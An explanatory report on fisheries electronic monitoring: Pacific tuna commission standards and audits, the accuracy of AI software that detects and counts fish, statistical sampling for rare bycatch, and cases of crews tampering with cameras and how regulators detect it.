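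Island countries can build on the electronic monitoring standards written by the Pacific Islands Forum Fisheries Agency (FFA), whose 17 members include Australia and New Zealand. Those standards went before the commission in 2022, and the working group's chair took them into account when editing the commission's own standards in June 2026. Under the commission's text, a review center may be run by one member, a group of neighboring countries or a private company. Island countries could share a center instead of each paying for its own, but they would still need a legal right to the footage from foreign vessels.

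The table shows what each party could do with the records under the US draft and the working group's position in mid-2026.

| Party | Access to footage | Other role |
|---|---|---|
| Flag state | Reviews it or hires a reviewer | Submits the EM data and investigates its vessels |
| Coastal state | Unsettled where the flag state runs the program | Can ask the flag state to investigate |
| Commission secretariat | Possibly a sample during audits | Receives the EM data and audits national programs |
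| Commission's scientific provider | None routinely | Uses the EM data to assess fish stocks |
| Owner and crew | Live pictures on the vessel's display | Look after the equipment and report faults |

Privacy law is the main obstacle to sharing the video more widely. Several members told the working group that their laws would prevent them from routinely sending recordings of identifiable people to the secretariat or another outside body. Some said they could not send the same raw footage to the flag state and the secretariat at the same time. The secretariat would therefore receive electronic monitoring (EM) data instead of video, within 120 days of the vessel unloading its catch. Members worried that 120 days could be too short after a very long trip.

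When the flag state keeps the video, other governments have a harder time using it as evidence. A member that asks for an investigation is supposed to send all the relevant evidence it has. If the only evidence of a violation on the high seas is on a hard drive in the flag state's review center, other governments may not know enough to ask. Satellite tracking or a port inspection might give them grounds for suspicion, but neither would show a crew cutting the fins off a shark. The US draft directs members to use the program's information to support investigations, which helps only if the flag state's reviewers report what they see.

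The public would see even less than in New Zealand, where anyone can request footage. The US draft keeps detailed data confidential under the commission's rules. After comments from Taiwan, the United States added a reference to the stricter rules for high-seas enforcement data. Environmental and industry groups can attend the commission's main meetings but not its assessment of members' compliance. ISSF hopes a review of the data rules planned for 2026 will eventually allow them to attend.

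The tuna commissions also differ on how long footage must be kept. The Atlantic commission requires storage for three years after review, unless national rules set a shorter period. The Indian Ocean commission leaves the period to flag states, and the eastern Pacific commission has not set one. For the western and central Pacific, the working group's latest proposal is to keep both footage and EM data for one year after the deadline for a member's annual report. Some members wanted a shorter or looser requirement for footage that nobody had reviewed. That would save on storage, but auditors would lose the recordings they need to find out what reviewers had skipped.

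### Checking a government that reviews its own fleet

Governments hold many of the region's catch limits on behalf of their fleets. If a reviewer finds unreported bigeye, the flag state may have to count it against its limit, and if the reviewer finds an illegal shark catch, the flag state has to investigate its own vessel. New England's review companies have a similar conflict of interest, but NOAA Fisheries can check their work. No authority above the flag states has an automatic right to check reviews of high-seas footage.

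The interim standards bar a reviewer from working for a fishing company in the monitored fishery or having another direct conflict of interest, but do not stop a government from using its own officials as reviewers. Some members think this is enough if the officials are free from industry influence. Others want a clearer separation between reviewers and anyone with a stake in the fishing, as in the regional observer program. The disagreement was still unresolved in June 2026, when the draft's entry for the independence of reviewers and review centers contained only the word "suggestions" and two question marks.

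A second reviewer within the same program can catch honest mistakes. At least one member already has a senior reviewer re-examine footage covering about 10% of fishing effort without seeing the original results, and checks new staff more closely. But a colleague in the same office would find it hard to challenge a deliberate policy of overlooking violations, so the working group separated this quality control from an independent check by the secretariat.

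Members considered having the secretariat, an outside company or the national programs re-examine footage. In WCPFC's *Comments on ERandEM IWG Proposed Assurance and Audit Process for EM Standards* (2026), the European Union initially preferred the secretariat, because different reviewers would find it harder to apply the same method. Several other members wanted the national programs to do the work, citing privacy and cost. By June support had grown for a compromise in which the secretariat would examine a sample of footage or results during periodic audits, if necessary at the member's own review center, where an auditor could watch the video without taking a copy abroad.

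That compromise would work only if the auditor chose the sample. Suppose national reviewers fail to report violations on 5% of the sets they examine. If the auditor draws 50 of those sets at random, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one unreported violation, or 64% with 20 sets. If the national program selects the footage, it can leave those sets out. The auditor also needs to draw from sets the program never reviewed, since a program could avoid finding violations by not reviewing footage from certain vessels.

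The audit questionnaire that WCPFC (2026) published in September deals mainly with procedures. Auditors would interview program staff, inspect documents and rate whether the program fully meets, substantially meets or falls below each standard. They could ask for training records, conflict-of-interest declarations, the method for selecting sets, and comparisons between the first and second reviewers. A program that fell short would normally have 90 days to correct the problem. Members had not decided how often audits would take place.

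An auditor asking these questions could identify a program with untrained reviewers or no second check, but would be much less likely to identify one with excellent paperwork and reviewers who were deliberately lenient with certain vessels. The working group wanted to audit whole programs instead of inspecting individual vessels, partly to limit the burden on members, so it agreed that one monitoring plan could represent a group of similar vessels. To find out whether a particular vessel's cameras worked, an auditor would have to look at its footage or equipment records.

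The commission could also compare camera data with records that the review center does not control. WCPFC's *ERandEM IWG Proposed Assurance and Audit Process for EM Standards* (2026) suggested cross-checks against satellite tracking and logbooks. Satellite tracks can show that a vessel was moving as if it were fishing when the program recorded no sets. Landed weights can reveal tuna missing from the camera data, but not a turtle that the crew threw back.

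All of this needs staff. The secretariat had recently reduced the role of its observer program manager, and in April it told members that it could not estimate the cost of audits until they defined the secretariat's duties. The United States had proposed a dedicated coordinator. Its consultative draft would also have treated incomplete or inaccurate EM data as a serious violation by the responsible member. That penalty might discourage careless reporting, but the secretariat would still have to detect missing data.

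### The December 2026 meeting

The commission met in Port Vila, Vanuatu, in December 2026. During the meeting, Ligaiula (2026) reported in *WCPFC urged to strengthen monitoring of fishing impacts on marine species* that the commission's scientific and compliance committees had both pointed out the need for more monitoring of longliners. The Earth Island Institute wanted 20% coverage as an interim step and a timetable for reaching 100%, by observers or cameras.

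The meeting had closed by 6 December. Members had agreed on a target for the size of the bigeye stock and an interim arrangement for South Pacific albacore, but had left other decisions that Pacific Island countries wanted unresolved, according to PINA's *WCPFC23 closes with progress on bigeye tuna and interim arrangements* (2026). The outcome of the US camera proposal was not yet clear. Without it or a similar measure, the general minimum for longliners stays at 5%, and only members that take up the larger bigeye limit have to do more.

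## Software that identifies and counts fish in the video

A Pacific longline fleet that used cameras to reach the 20% coverage in the US proposal would need people to watch a fifth of its hauls. Review is the largest continuing cost of a camera program, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Considerations for artificial intelligence and machine learning applications in electronic monitoring* (2023), so many agencies and companies want software to do part of it. A human reviewer does several jobs at once. Software usually handles them as separate tasks:

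- finding the parts of the recording in which the crew are fishing, which the winch sensors usually do already
- detecting each fish, by drawing a box or outline around it in a single frame
- tracking the fish from frame to frame, so that a fish in view for ten seconds counts once and not 120 times
- naming the species
- measuring the fish's length
- flagging turtles, seabirds and other protected animals, which may appear once in hundreds of hours

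### Training a detector

Most of these systems use neural networks, programs whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers. To train a detector, people draw a box around every fish in thousands of frames and label each box with a species. The network predicts where the fish are, and a training program compares the predictions with the labels and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the images, the developers test the network on labeled frames they kept out of training.

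They usually report two measures:

precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all fish present

If 100 fish come aboard and the software reports 120, of which 90 are real, its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%. The network gives each detection a confidence score, and the developers choose how high the score must be for a detection to count. With a lower threshold, the software finds more fish but usually produces more false alarms.

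### The 2016–2017 competitions

From November 2016 to April 2017, The Nature Conservancy ran a public competition to identify fish in still images from fishing vessels. Its partners included AFMA and Archipelago Marine Research. By its count, 2,293 teams took part. Contestants received 3,792 labeled images and had to sort more images into eight classes: six kinds of fish, "others" and "no fish". Albacore tuna made up 45% of the labeled images. Only 67 showed moonfish, and many of those were nearly identical images from the same few seconds of video.

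Felix Yu (flyyufelix, 2017), who finished eighth, mapped which parts of an image affected the network's answer and found that they were often parts of the boat. Each boat tended to catch particular species, so a network could guess the fish by recognizing the boat. Shperber (2017) reports in *What I've learned from Kaggle's fisheries competition* that a network reached about 99% accuracy when Shperber and a teammate split the images at random, which put the same boats in both training and testing. When they kept one boat out of training, the network hardly beat random guessing.

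Entries across the competition showed the same weakness in the final round, which added about 12,000 images, many from unfamiliar boats. The round was scored by log loss, which heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. Shperber reports that the leading score worsened from about 0.2 to 1.06, equivalent to the typical probability given to the right answer falling from 82% to 35%. A sample entry published at the start as a benchmark finished 30th. Yu's team had used the boat's identity as a clue whenever the software could not confidently locate the fish, which helped on familiar boats but badly hurt its results on new ones.

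A second competition in 2017 was the first to use actual fishing video, according to DrivenData, which hosted it. The fishing blog Through the Gaps (2019) quoted Christopher McGuire of The Nature Conservancy as saying the winners had proved "that automated review is now. Not in five years". Later studies support his claim for counting large fish that the crew keep, but much less for discards and rare species.

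### Finding a fish is easier than naming it

Researchers still had few public images from working vessels. Kay and Merrifield (2021), in *The Fishnet Open Images Database*, released 86,029 of them, taken by 73 cameras on tuna longliners in the western and central Pacific. About half of their test images came from cameras that also supplied training images, and half from cameras that did not:

| Task | Familiar cameras | Unfamiliar cameras |
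|---|---|---|
| Naming the species (21 species), share correct | 80.3% | 62.4% |
| Naming the broader group (10 groups), share correct | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Detecting any fish, average precision score | 46.6 | 53.0 |

The average precision score combines precision and recall with how closely the boxes fit the fish, so a score of 50 does not mean the software found half the fish. The detector worked well on video from unfamiliar cameras, but the species classifier did not. The classifier's accuracy also depended heavily on having enough examples. It correctly identified 79.9% of tuna but only 41.5% of other fish, which made up less than 15% of the labeled catch. These include the sharks and other bycatch for which independent monitoring matters most.

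The footage is part of the difficulty. *AutoFish* (2025) notes that deck cameras cover a wide area, so each fish occupies few pixels. Its images show fish on a conveyor belt and come with outlines and measured lengths, which Fishnet lacks. *Real-Time Detection and Counting Method for Distant-Water Tuna Based on Improved YOLOv10n-EMCNet* reports that glare, darkness, blur and overlapping fish reduce recall and interrupt tracking on distant-water tuna vessels.

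### Discards on six British trawlers

Fish are harder to identify and count on trawlers, because dozens of species may cross a conveyor belt together while the crew reach over them. *CatchMonitor* (French, Mackiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested a system on video from six trawlers. Scottish government scientists supplied the video from four of them, and Cefas, a British government laboratory, supplied the rest.

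The software outlines each fish on the belt. A tracker uses the belt's speed and the fish's recent movement to predict where the fish will be in the next frame. The software counts a fish as discarded when about a third of its outline has entered the area over the discard chute. It then identifies the species by averaging its predictions over up to 50 images of that fish.

The researchers had about 110 hours of training video but too few people to label it all. To use the unlabeled fish, they trained the classifier to give the same answer for a lightly altered picture of a fish and a heavily altered one. This raised average accuracy per species from 44% to 54%.

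They tested the system on about 20 hours of other video from the same six vessels. Several analysts had counted the discards, with an average total of 13,033 fish. The software counted 18,537, or 42% more. Results varied enormously by species:

| Species | Analysts' average count | Software's count | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bib | 707 | 699 | 76% | 75% |
| Gurnard | 3,724 | 3,170 | 66% | 57% |
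| Horse mackerel | 75 | 73 | 44% | 42% |
| Cod | 2 | 136 | 0.5% | 29% |
| Norway pout | 118 | 1,790 | 5% | 78% |
| Crab | 412 | 0 | none detected | 0% |

The horse mackerel total is almost exactly right only because the errors cancel out. Fewer than half of the 73 fish the software counted matched one that an analyst had logged. The false cod detections would matter more in a program like the Danish one, which deducted discarded cod from a vessel's quota.

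Crab scored zero because the training images contained none, and the same was true of 11 other categories. The software's count of Norway pout differed from the analysts' because it included the many that had spilled from the guts of larger fish, which the analysts knew not to count as catch.

Human analysts are also an imperfect standard for judging the software. On a measure combining precision and recall, they scored 45% against one another on the Scottish videos and 68% on the Cefas ones. Some of that disagreement is about timing, because an analyst facing a crowded belt may log all the fish at once, before they reach the chute. The software scored 48% against the analysts. French and colleagues describe this as slightly ahead of the Scottish analysts, but the software's score covers all six vessels, so the two scores are not based on the same footage.

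The system outlines fish with a method published in 2017, so newer software could probably do better on the same video. To improve results, the researchers also suggest recording 30 frames per second and asking crews to keep their hands off the last 50 to 75 centimeters of the belt.

### Retained and discarded catch on a longliner

Fish come aboard a longliner one at a time, which makes them much easier to count. Tryolabs and The Nature Conservancy's *Monitoring Fishing Activity on the Edge* (2026) describes a system that ran aboard a working longliner in the eastern tropical Pacific. Tryolabs, a software company, built the system.

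The software draws an imaginary line along the edge of the deck. It records a fish as kept if it crosses the line from the water and stays aboard, and as discarded if it crosses back. Crews also release some fish without lifting them from the water. To find these, the software searches the day's detections for animals at the surface that never crossed the line.

Expert reviewers had logged about 5,000 catches on 191 hauls. Labeling is slow, so annotators drew boxes around only about 1,100 of these catches, from 29 hauls. The test used six days of fishing, or about 90 hours of video, that the developers had kept out of training:

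| What happened to the fish | Share the software missed | False alerts, as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 6% | 2% |
| Brought aboard, then discarded | 40% | 57% |
| Released in the water | 23% | 29% |

Tracking fish across frames accounts for part of the good result on kept fish. The detector found only 69% of the fish in single frames, but a fish it misses in one frame may be clear in the next, so the complete system can find many more. The system found every yellowfin tuna and dolphinfish that the crew kept, although it often missed or confused swordfish and marlin. It also found seven catches that the expert reviewers had overlooked.

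The test contained few discards, so the error rates for them are rough. Those rates still matter because monitoring discards is a main reason for having cameras, and the software did worst on fish that crews brought aboard and then threw back. The developers also tested the software on held-out days of fishing rather than on a held-out vessel, so they did not repeat the test that many entries failed in 2017.

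Early versions of the software misidentified hoses, buoys and crew members' boots as fish. The developers added about 14,500 pictures without any fish to the training images, which improved the detection score by a quarter. They also tried software that recognizes a fish again when it reappears after being hidden from view, but dropped it because it sometimes mistook a new fish for an earlier one.

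In a small trial of length measurement, overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, so the average error was 0.3 centimeters, with a spread of 10 centimeters either way. Measurements like these would be good enough to estimate the average size of the catch, but not to prove that a particular fish was 5 centimeters below the legal limit.

### Searching for rare animals

A false alarm rate that is harmless for tuna can swamp the alerts for a rare animal. Australian longliners with cameras logged about 1.2 turtles per 100,000 hooks. Suppose a turtle detector has 95% recall and raises one false alarm per 1,000 hooks. For every 100,000 hooks:

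true alerts = 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14

false alerts = 100,000 / 1,000 = 100

The software produces nearly 90 false alerts for each true one, so its precision is about 1%. An agency that counted every alert as a turtle would overstate the turtle catch more than eightyfold.

The same detector could still save a lot of work. If each set has 2,000 hooks and takes ten hours to haul, 100,000 hooks produce 500 hours of video. Checking 101 clips of 30 seconds each takes less than an hour. The clips are so quick to check that it makes sense to accept more false alarms to find more turtles.

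Reviewers also need to know how many turtles the software misses. To get 20 turtles for a test, people would have to watch about 1.7 million hooks being hauled. Even if the software found 19 of the 20, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%.

An agency can avoid relying on that estimate by having people check every alert and also watch a random share of the unflagged video. It adds the confirmed turtles to an estimate of the missed ones, scaled up from the sample. If *r* is the share of unflagged video that people watch, *s* is the software's recall and *N* is the number of turtles, each in a different stretch of video, then the typical error in the total is:

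error = √((1 − *r*)(1 − *s*) / (*rN*))

With 20 turtles and a 10% sample, the error in the estimate is 67% without software, 42% if the software finds 60% of the turtles, and 15% if it finds 95%. The estimate stays unbiased even if the software performs worse than its developers expected. Software could therefore be most useful for the rare species that random review estimates least accurately, as long as people also watch some of the video it did not flag.

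Software can't count an animal that the camera never records. Neidig, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Employing an innovative underwater camera to improve electronic monitoring*, studied 68 hauls on a longliner in the Gulf of Mexico. The crew did not bring aboard any of the sharks longer than 2 meters. Reviewers recorded 32 of these sharks from the overhead cameras and 43 when they also had video from an underwater camera.

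### Processing the video aboard

Tryolabs and The Nature Conservancy put a small computer on the longliner so that results would be available before the hard drive reached shore. Each day the computer sent a report by satellite with a count, a map and a short clip of every catch it detected. The vessel averaged about 26 catches per haul. If each clip lasts ten seconds, a haul produces just over four minutes of video to transmit, compared with roughly 15 hours from each camera.

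The report also gave each day's fishing a risk score from 1 to 3, to help people ashore decide what to check first. A mismatch with the skipper's log, an illegal species or fishing in a protected area counted most. Missing video counted less, because the developers did not want technical faults alone to make a vessel look risky.

Missing processing turned out to be a serious problem. To save energy, the crew usually cut the computer's power in the evening, often before it had finished the day's video. Tryolabs and The Nature Conservancy compared counts for five days in 2025:

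| Day | Skipper's log | Expert reviewers | Software aboard | Software, all video processed later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | 29 | 45 | 18 | 33 |
| 17 February | 43 | 44 | 21 | 28 |
| 15 March | 27 | 28 | 16 | 20 |
| 17 March | 7 | 16 | 9 | 17 |
| 20 March | 10 | 11 | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 116 | 144 | 69 | 111 |

The computer left between 21% and 45% of the video unprocessed and counted fewer than half as many catches as the reviewers did. Processing all of the video later recovered just over half of the missing catches (42 of 75), which the developers describe as most of the gap. Some of those 42 may have been false alerts.

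On 15 February, the skipper logged 16 fewer fish than the reviewers found, and the software aboard counted even fewer than the skipper had logged. Its report would therefore have given nobody ashore a reason to suspect that fish were missing from the log.

The developers could diagnose the problem only because the full video existed. If a vessel sent the clips and deleted the rest, reviewers could reject false alerts but could not recover a discard that the software had missed. They also could not draw a random sample of unflagged video, and nobody could run better software on old trips. productOps and The Nature Conservancy's *On the Edge* (2024) describes an earlier Costa Rican project with a safer aim, using the onboard computer to prioritize fishing activity for human review. If the vessel keeps the whole recording, a poor choice delays the review of a haul but does not lose the footage.

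### How much time does software save?

Nobody appears to have published a measured saving from an operating monitoring program. The commonly cited figure comes from a NOAA page promoting small businesses the agency has funded, which says that Catchvision, a product of the company Ai.Fish, saves "up to 80%" of review time. This is a maximum, given without naming a fleet or a basis for comparison. Justin Kay, who co-wrote the Fishnet study, also worked for Ai.Fish. In the 2015 New England estimates, review made up 43% of the cost of camera monitoring, so cutting review costs by 80% would reduce the total by about a third.

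The Pacific States Marine Fisheries Commission, which helps regulate fishing on the US West Coast and in Alaska, had a year and a half of footage waiting for review when bioGraphic reported on the problem. The commission has since joined a project to test AI-assisted review in Alaska's halibut fishery. Caren Brady, a program manager there, hoped the project could lower costs and speed up review, according to National Fisherman's *Grant will aid use of AI in electronic monitoring*.

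In 2022, when the Australian Fisheries Management Authority (AFMA) described its 2020 program review, it listed faster analysis through AI among the expected benefits that had not arrived. It planned to have reviewers draw boxes around fish during ordinary video review to produce training data.

AFMA's new review platform, in use by June 2026, can accept AI tools. AFMA says these tools will speed up analysis and might improve species identification, but it gives no figures. People still review the footage, and AFMA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* says the agency is still investigating AI for its monitoring program.

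AFMA staff are also working with CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, on software for longliners that catch Patagonian toothfish in sub-Antarctic waters. Tuck, Untiedt and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Catch Monitoring with AI*, presented early results from models that count toothfish and bycatch such as skates and grenadiers. They hope to count the catch in real time and measure the length of the fish, but their summary gives no error rates.

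### Why training footage is scarce

Labeling video to train a fish detector is affordable, at least for one fishery. Tryolabs and The Nature Conservancy estimated that labeling 324 catches with bounding boxes cost $923, and found that the detector improved more slowly beyond that number. Getting permission to use video from many different vessels is harder, but developers need this variety because accuracy drops on unfamiliar cameras.

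Vessel operators and fisheries agencies often share ownership of the footage under privacy contracts that restrict its distribution. To assemble the Fishnet image dataset, Kay and Merrifield had to negotiate with management agencies and camera companies. They then blurred people's faces and left out camera angles that could identify a vessel. The images they released in 2021 came from a single fishery and did not yet include encounters with protected species.

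Deletion rules, such as AFMA's six-month limit, further reduce the supply of footage. AFMA's privacy notice for crews mentions disclosure to CSIRO for developing technology, and AFMA requires any AI tool it uses to run inside its own secure systems. That keeps Australian footage from developers who need to test their software on unfamiliar boats.

Developers can get around some of these limits by sharing a trained network instead of the video. Tryolabs adapted a network trained on Fishnet to the longliner and planned to publish the result, though confidentiality agreements keep its own training images private. Another fishery can adapt that network with a few hundred labeled catches of its own, but it cannot check the original labels or find out which conditions the training images left out.

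## Tampering, blocked views and equipment failure

The crew of the longliner in the Tryolabs trial cut the computer's power early, but the developers could still process the video later because the cameras had recorded it. Nobody can reconstruct a haul that the cameras missed or filmed through a smeared lens.

### How records get lost

Video goes missing or becomes useless in several ways:

- Equipment fails. Water gets into a connector, a hard drive dies, or the vessel loses power.
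- The crew neglect it. Salt and fish scales build up on a lens that nobody wipes, although AFMA recommends cleaning the cameras every day.
- Something blocks the view. A deckhand stands in front of the sorting table, or the crew stack gear under a camera.
- The crew handle fish outside the filmed area. The footage then looks complete, so the reviewer has no gap to notice.
- Somebody interferes deliberately, by cutting the power, covering a lens or moving a camera.

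The footage seldom shows whether a blocked view or an outage was deliberate. The crew may have forgotten to wipe a dirty lens or left it dirty on purpose, and a power cut looks the same on the recording whether the generator failed or somebody pulled a plug.

Measured losses are around 5% in the two programs with usable figures, at 4.6% of the hours at sea in the Solomon Islands trial and 5.1% of the hauls selected for review in British Columbia in 2011/12. Gravelle judged from the type of problem that crews could have caused about half of the British Columbia losses, so deliberate interference spoiled between zero and about 2.6% of the selected hauls. Neither program's loss rate includes fish that the crew handled out of view.

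### Why the missing hauls matter more than their number

Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 hauls in a season, and crews illegally discard fish on 200 of them, or 2%. The cameras fail to record 500 hauls. The table compares faults that occur at random with faults that coincide with half of the violations.

| | Hauls | Violations, random faults | Violations, concentrated in the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 9,500 | 190 | 100 |
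| Unrecorded | 500 | 10 | 100 |
| Violation rate on the recorded hauls | | 2.0% | 1.05% |

With random faults, the recorded hauls give the right rate. With concentrated violations, an agency that scaled up from the recorded hauls would estimate 105 violations when there were 200. The general relationship is:

true rate = (1 − *m*) × rate on recorded hauls + *m* × rate on unrecorded hauls

Here *m* is the share of hauls without usable video. The agency can measure everything except the last rate, which could be from zero to 100%. If it finds 100 violations on the 9,500 recorded hauls, the fleet's total is between 100 and 600. Watching more video would not narrow that range, because the example assumes reviewers watched every recorded haul. Reducing the hauls without usable video from 500 to 100 would narrow it to roughly 100 to 200.

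Even without tampering, gaps in the footage are uneven. Spray covers lenses in rough weather, and a big catch crowds the deck and hides fish from the camera. Hauls in these conditions probably differ from other hauls in what the crew catch and throw back.

When the video of a haul was unusable, British Columbia's reviewers replaced it with another haul from the same trip. This is reasonable if the fault was accidental. But a skipper who deliberately spoils the video of one bad haul cuts that haul's chance of being reviewed from about 10% to zero, unless the program treats unusable video as a reason to investigate.

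An agency can check whether a vessel's gaps fall in suspicious places. Suppose a vessel makes 20% of its hauls beside a closed area and has six gaps in a season, five of them there. If faults were random, the chance of at least five out of six would be:

6 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8 + 0.2⁶ = 0.0016

That is about one in 625. But in a fleet of 200 honest vessels with six gaps each, there is about a 27% chance that at least one would show such a pattern. Such a result justifies a closer look at the vessel but would be weak evidence in court.

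### Cases of interference

Public cases of fishers interfering with cameras are rare. The clearest is from British Columbia, where Scott Steer ran the groundfish vessel Pacific Titan for its owners in 2010. Hume (2013) reports in *Dishonest fisherman jailed, banned for 10 years* that a judge convicted Steer on eight counts for turning off the camera system and repeatedly landing and selling unrecorded fish. He landed much of the fish at night, when his crew were away, and told the owners that the catch had not covered the cost of fuel.

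The judge sentenced Steer to six months in jail and banned him from fishing for ten years. He considered even a Can$100,000 fine inadequate, but thought Steer could not pay more than Can$1,000. He also ordered Steer to pay Can$15,000 to a crew member who had gone three months without wages.

People raised the alarm in this case. Westerly News' *Fishing boat master found guilty of crimes against Fisheries Act* reports that suspicion grew after Steer caught less tuna than expected on three trips, and that one of the owners had heard rumors of earlier illegal sales. Prosecutors linked him to an alias and to a cellphone used to arrange a shipment of frozen fillets. Their case required eight days of evidence and 13 witnesses. The article reports seven convictions but does not mention the cameras, so the account of the camera offense depends on Hume.

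A second Canadian case shows that prosecution is easier when skippers have a duty to keep the monitoring system running, because prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone broke it on purpose. A court fined a crab skipper Can$18,000 for failing to keep his system working accurately around the clock during three weeks in 2018, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Two commercial crab harvesters face significant fines for Fisheries Act violations* (2023). The department did not say whether he had disabled the equipment or how anyone noticed. The vessel had still recorded some evidence, including images of a deckhand baiting longline hooks on a boat licensed only for traps. The judgment came in January 2023, almost five years after the offense.

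Outside Canada, the closest public cases involve stored video or other monitoring equipment. In the United States, government lawyers issued a $53,000 penalty notice in January 2026. Deckboss' *Multiple alleged violations draw $53,000 penalty* (2026) lists allegations including failing to keep video for the required 120 days, intimidating an observer and throwing away the observer's samples. NOAA's *Enforcement Actions July December 2019* (2020) describes a $191,773 notice to a company, its manager and a chief engineer for eight alleged counts of tampering with a flow scale, which weighs fish as they pass along a conveyor. Neither notice alleges that anyone disabled a camera.

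New Zealand has prosecuted skippers over the satellite trackers that every commercial vessel must carry. FiskerForum reports that one skipper took his tracker off the boat, sealed it in waterproof bags and left it anchored to fishing buoys. The court fined him NZ$20,000 and ordered the forfeiture of the vessel. The Ministry for Primary Industries said in *Takaka commercial fisher who removed a geospatial position reporting device from vessel* that he had deliberately set out to get around the law.

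The shortage of camera interference cases could mean that few crews interfere with cameras, but it could also mean that agencies seldom notice, settle the matter with a warning or repair order, or prosecute the illegal fishing instead. By September 2023, Scottish officials had handled 11 cases involving scallop boats required to carry cameras, according to the Scottish Government's *Information and data relating to scallop dredging and fishing*. The cases were about using too many dredges, fishing in closed areas, and late or missing logbook data. None was about interference, but that is weak evidence that crews left the cameras alone, because Scotland's current offenses of interfering with a camera system did not take effect until June 2024.

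Crews sometimes break the rules in view of working cameras. In January 2025 a fisher from Lakes Entrance, in the Australian state of Victoria, pleaded guilty to mistreating sharks, landing an illegal catch and keeping an inaccurate logbook. AFMA's *Commercial fisher fined $4,000* says investigators used footage from the vessel's own cameras. If the cameras had been off, as they were in Steer's case, prosecutors would have had to find witnesses.

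Penalties for missing video therefore have to be at least as high as penalties for offences caught on video. A skipper who would lose A$50,000 for an illegal catch on film but only A$5,000 for a dead camera has a financial incentive to break the camera.

### Making interference visible

Designers try to make monitoring equipment tamper-evident, so that interference leaves a trace, because nobody can make equipment on someone else's boat impossible to break. The Pacific tuna commission's standards require physical safeguards, software safeguards or both. They also recommend a login history that shows who opened the system's settings and when, because a person can stop a camera from recording properly by changing them.

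The system must also keep a health log. WCPFC recommends that it distinguish planned shutdowns from sudden power cuts and record lost camera connections, recording errors and remaining disk space. The log shows when a failure happened, but often not why. Still, if power failed at the start of three hauls and returned after each one, an innocent explanation is hard to believe.

Backup power helps to preserve that record. The commission's edited draft of June 2026 gives 15 minutes as an example of how long a battery should keep the system recording. That is enough to save the files and record through a short power cut, but not to film a 12-hour longline haul.

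The draft proposes near-immediate status reports, which would include alerts when somebody shuts the system down by hand, alters data or tries to tamper with the equipment. Without such reports, a vessel may make several more trips with the same fault, because hard drives can take weeks to reach a review center. The draft is not yet consistent, since another clause only recommends regular health checks.

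Systems could also send or store a still image from each camera every hour to show whether the view is clear. Hourly images would reveal a camera that stays covered all day, but would have only a 50% chance of revealing one that is covered for 30 minutes at a random time. A crew who know the schedule can cover the camera between images, so unpredictable times would work better.

A New Zealand judge fined a skipper NZ$34,000 after he went fishing with a tracker that he had been warned was faulty. His lawyer argued that the boat was "not invisible", because officials had been able to examine the track on its GPS navigation system. The prosecutor replied that the GPS did not transmit the boat's position in real time, and that somebody would have had to board the vessel to download it (Otago Daily Times' *Fisherman fined $34k for breaches off Otago coast*). Similarly, a camera recording that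 survives aboard helps an investigator later, but it cannot alert anyone while the vessel is fishing.

Equipment health reports can't detect every form of evasion. A tracker left on a buoy may work normally while the boat is somewhere else, and a camera can run normally while the crew discard fish outside its view. Cutting power to the control box may stop the cameras, winch sensors and position receiver all at once. To detect these problems, an agency needs records from a source other than the control box.

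Such comparisons have exposed illegal fishing in British Columbia, where a skipper who wants to hide a landed fish has to make the logbook, video and dockside records agree. West Coast Now's *Prince Rupert poacher caught and prosecuted* (2023) describes a case involving 154 halibut and 467 sablefish, which began when Archipelago's reviewers found discrepancies in a vessel's trip records. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Court imposes a fine of nearly $37,000* (2025) describes a vessel owner who pleaded guilty to keeping and selling halibut from a closed fishery, and credits the logbooks, video, dockside monitoring and audit together.

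In Scotland, officers continuously monitor position and winch data from scallop boats near protected areas, and check the video if the two together suggest that a boat has fished inside one. This lets a team of three cover the fleet, but if a winch sensor fails, they lose some of the data that would prompt them to check the video.

### May a vessel keep fishing when the system fails?

Regulators can prevent some gaps by having crews test the equipment before every trip. Australian tuna longliners must do this, and must contact AFMA as soon as they discover a problem. What happens next depends heavily on the country. The table compares Australia's general approach with the stricter rules in the Scottish Government's *Scallop fishing* guidance.

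| When the system fails | Australia | Scottish scallop fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Before departure | The operator arranges repairs and discusses the options with AFMA | The boat must stay in port until the system works |
| During a trip | The boat may keep fishing, except in zones that require full monitoring | The skipper must report the fault immediately, and must stop fishing if the system also failed on the previous trip |
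| After the trip | The operator arranges repairs promptly, or for the earliest date agreed with the supplier | The boat may not start another trip until the system passes a remote inspection |

Scotland makes an exception for winch sensors, which owners have 28 days to repair. That is a generous limit, because the sensors help officers decide which video to watch. The camera offenses also apply to pelagic vessels, according to the Scottish Government's *Pelagic fishing* guidance.

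Scottish law also gives owners a reason to supervise their skippers. If anyone interferes with the system, that person, the skipper, the owner and any charterer all commit an offense. Fines can reach £50,000 in a lower court and are unlimited in a higher one, and a court can confiscate the fish and gear. For less serious cases, officers can offer a fixed penalty of £500 to £10,000. Under a similar rule, the owners of the Pacific Titan might have faced charges for Steer's conduct, even though he had cheated them too.

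Australia's exception for fully monitored zones follows from how reviewers use the video. Where they must check every haul, as in the gillnet zones that protect sea lions, they can't make up for a missing one. Elsewhere they need only a tenth of the hauls, so they can review another haul instead. But this reasoning holds only if faults are accidental, and a skipper who is allowed to keep fishing after a failure has something to gain from causing one.

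Ordering every vessel home when its system fails would remove that gain but would also hurt honest crews. Suppose systems fail on 5% of trips, on average halfway through the fishing. Letting the vessels continue leaves about 2.5% of the fleet's fishing unrecorded, while sending them home loses the fleet about 2.5% of its fishing time and uses extra fuel. Vessels far from port lose the most. A longliner that steams for two days to its fishing grounds and loses a camera on the first morning would spend four days travelling for almost no catch.

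A rule that stops vessels from fishing when monitoring equipment fails can also discourage honest reporting, because a skipper who would lose the rest of the trip by reporting a fault has a reason not to check the monitor. Automatic health reports weaken that incentive, so the rule works best with equipment that sends them.

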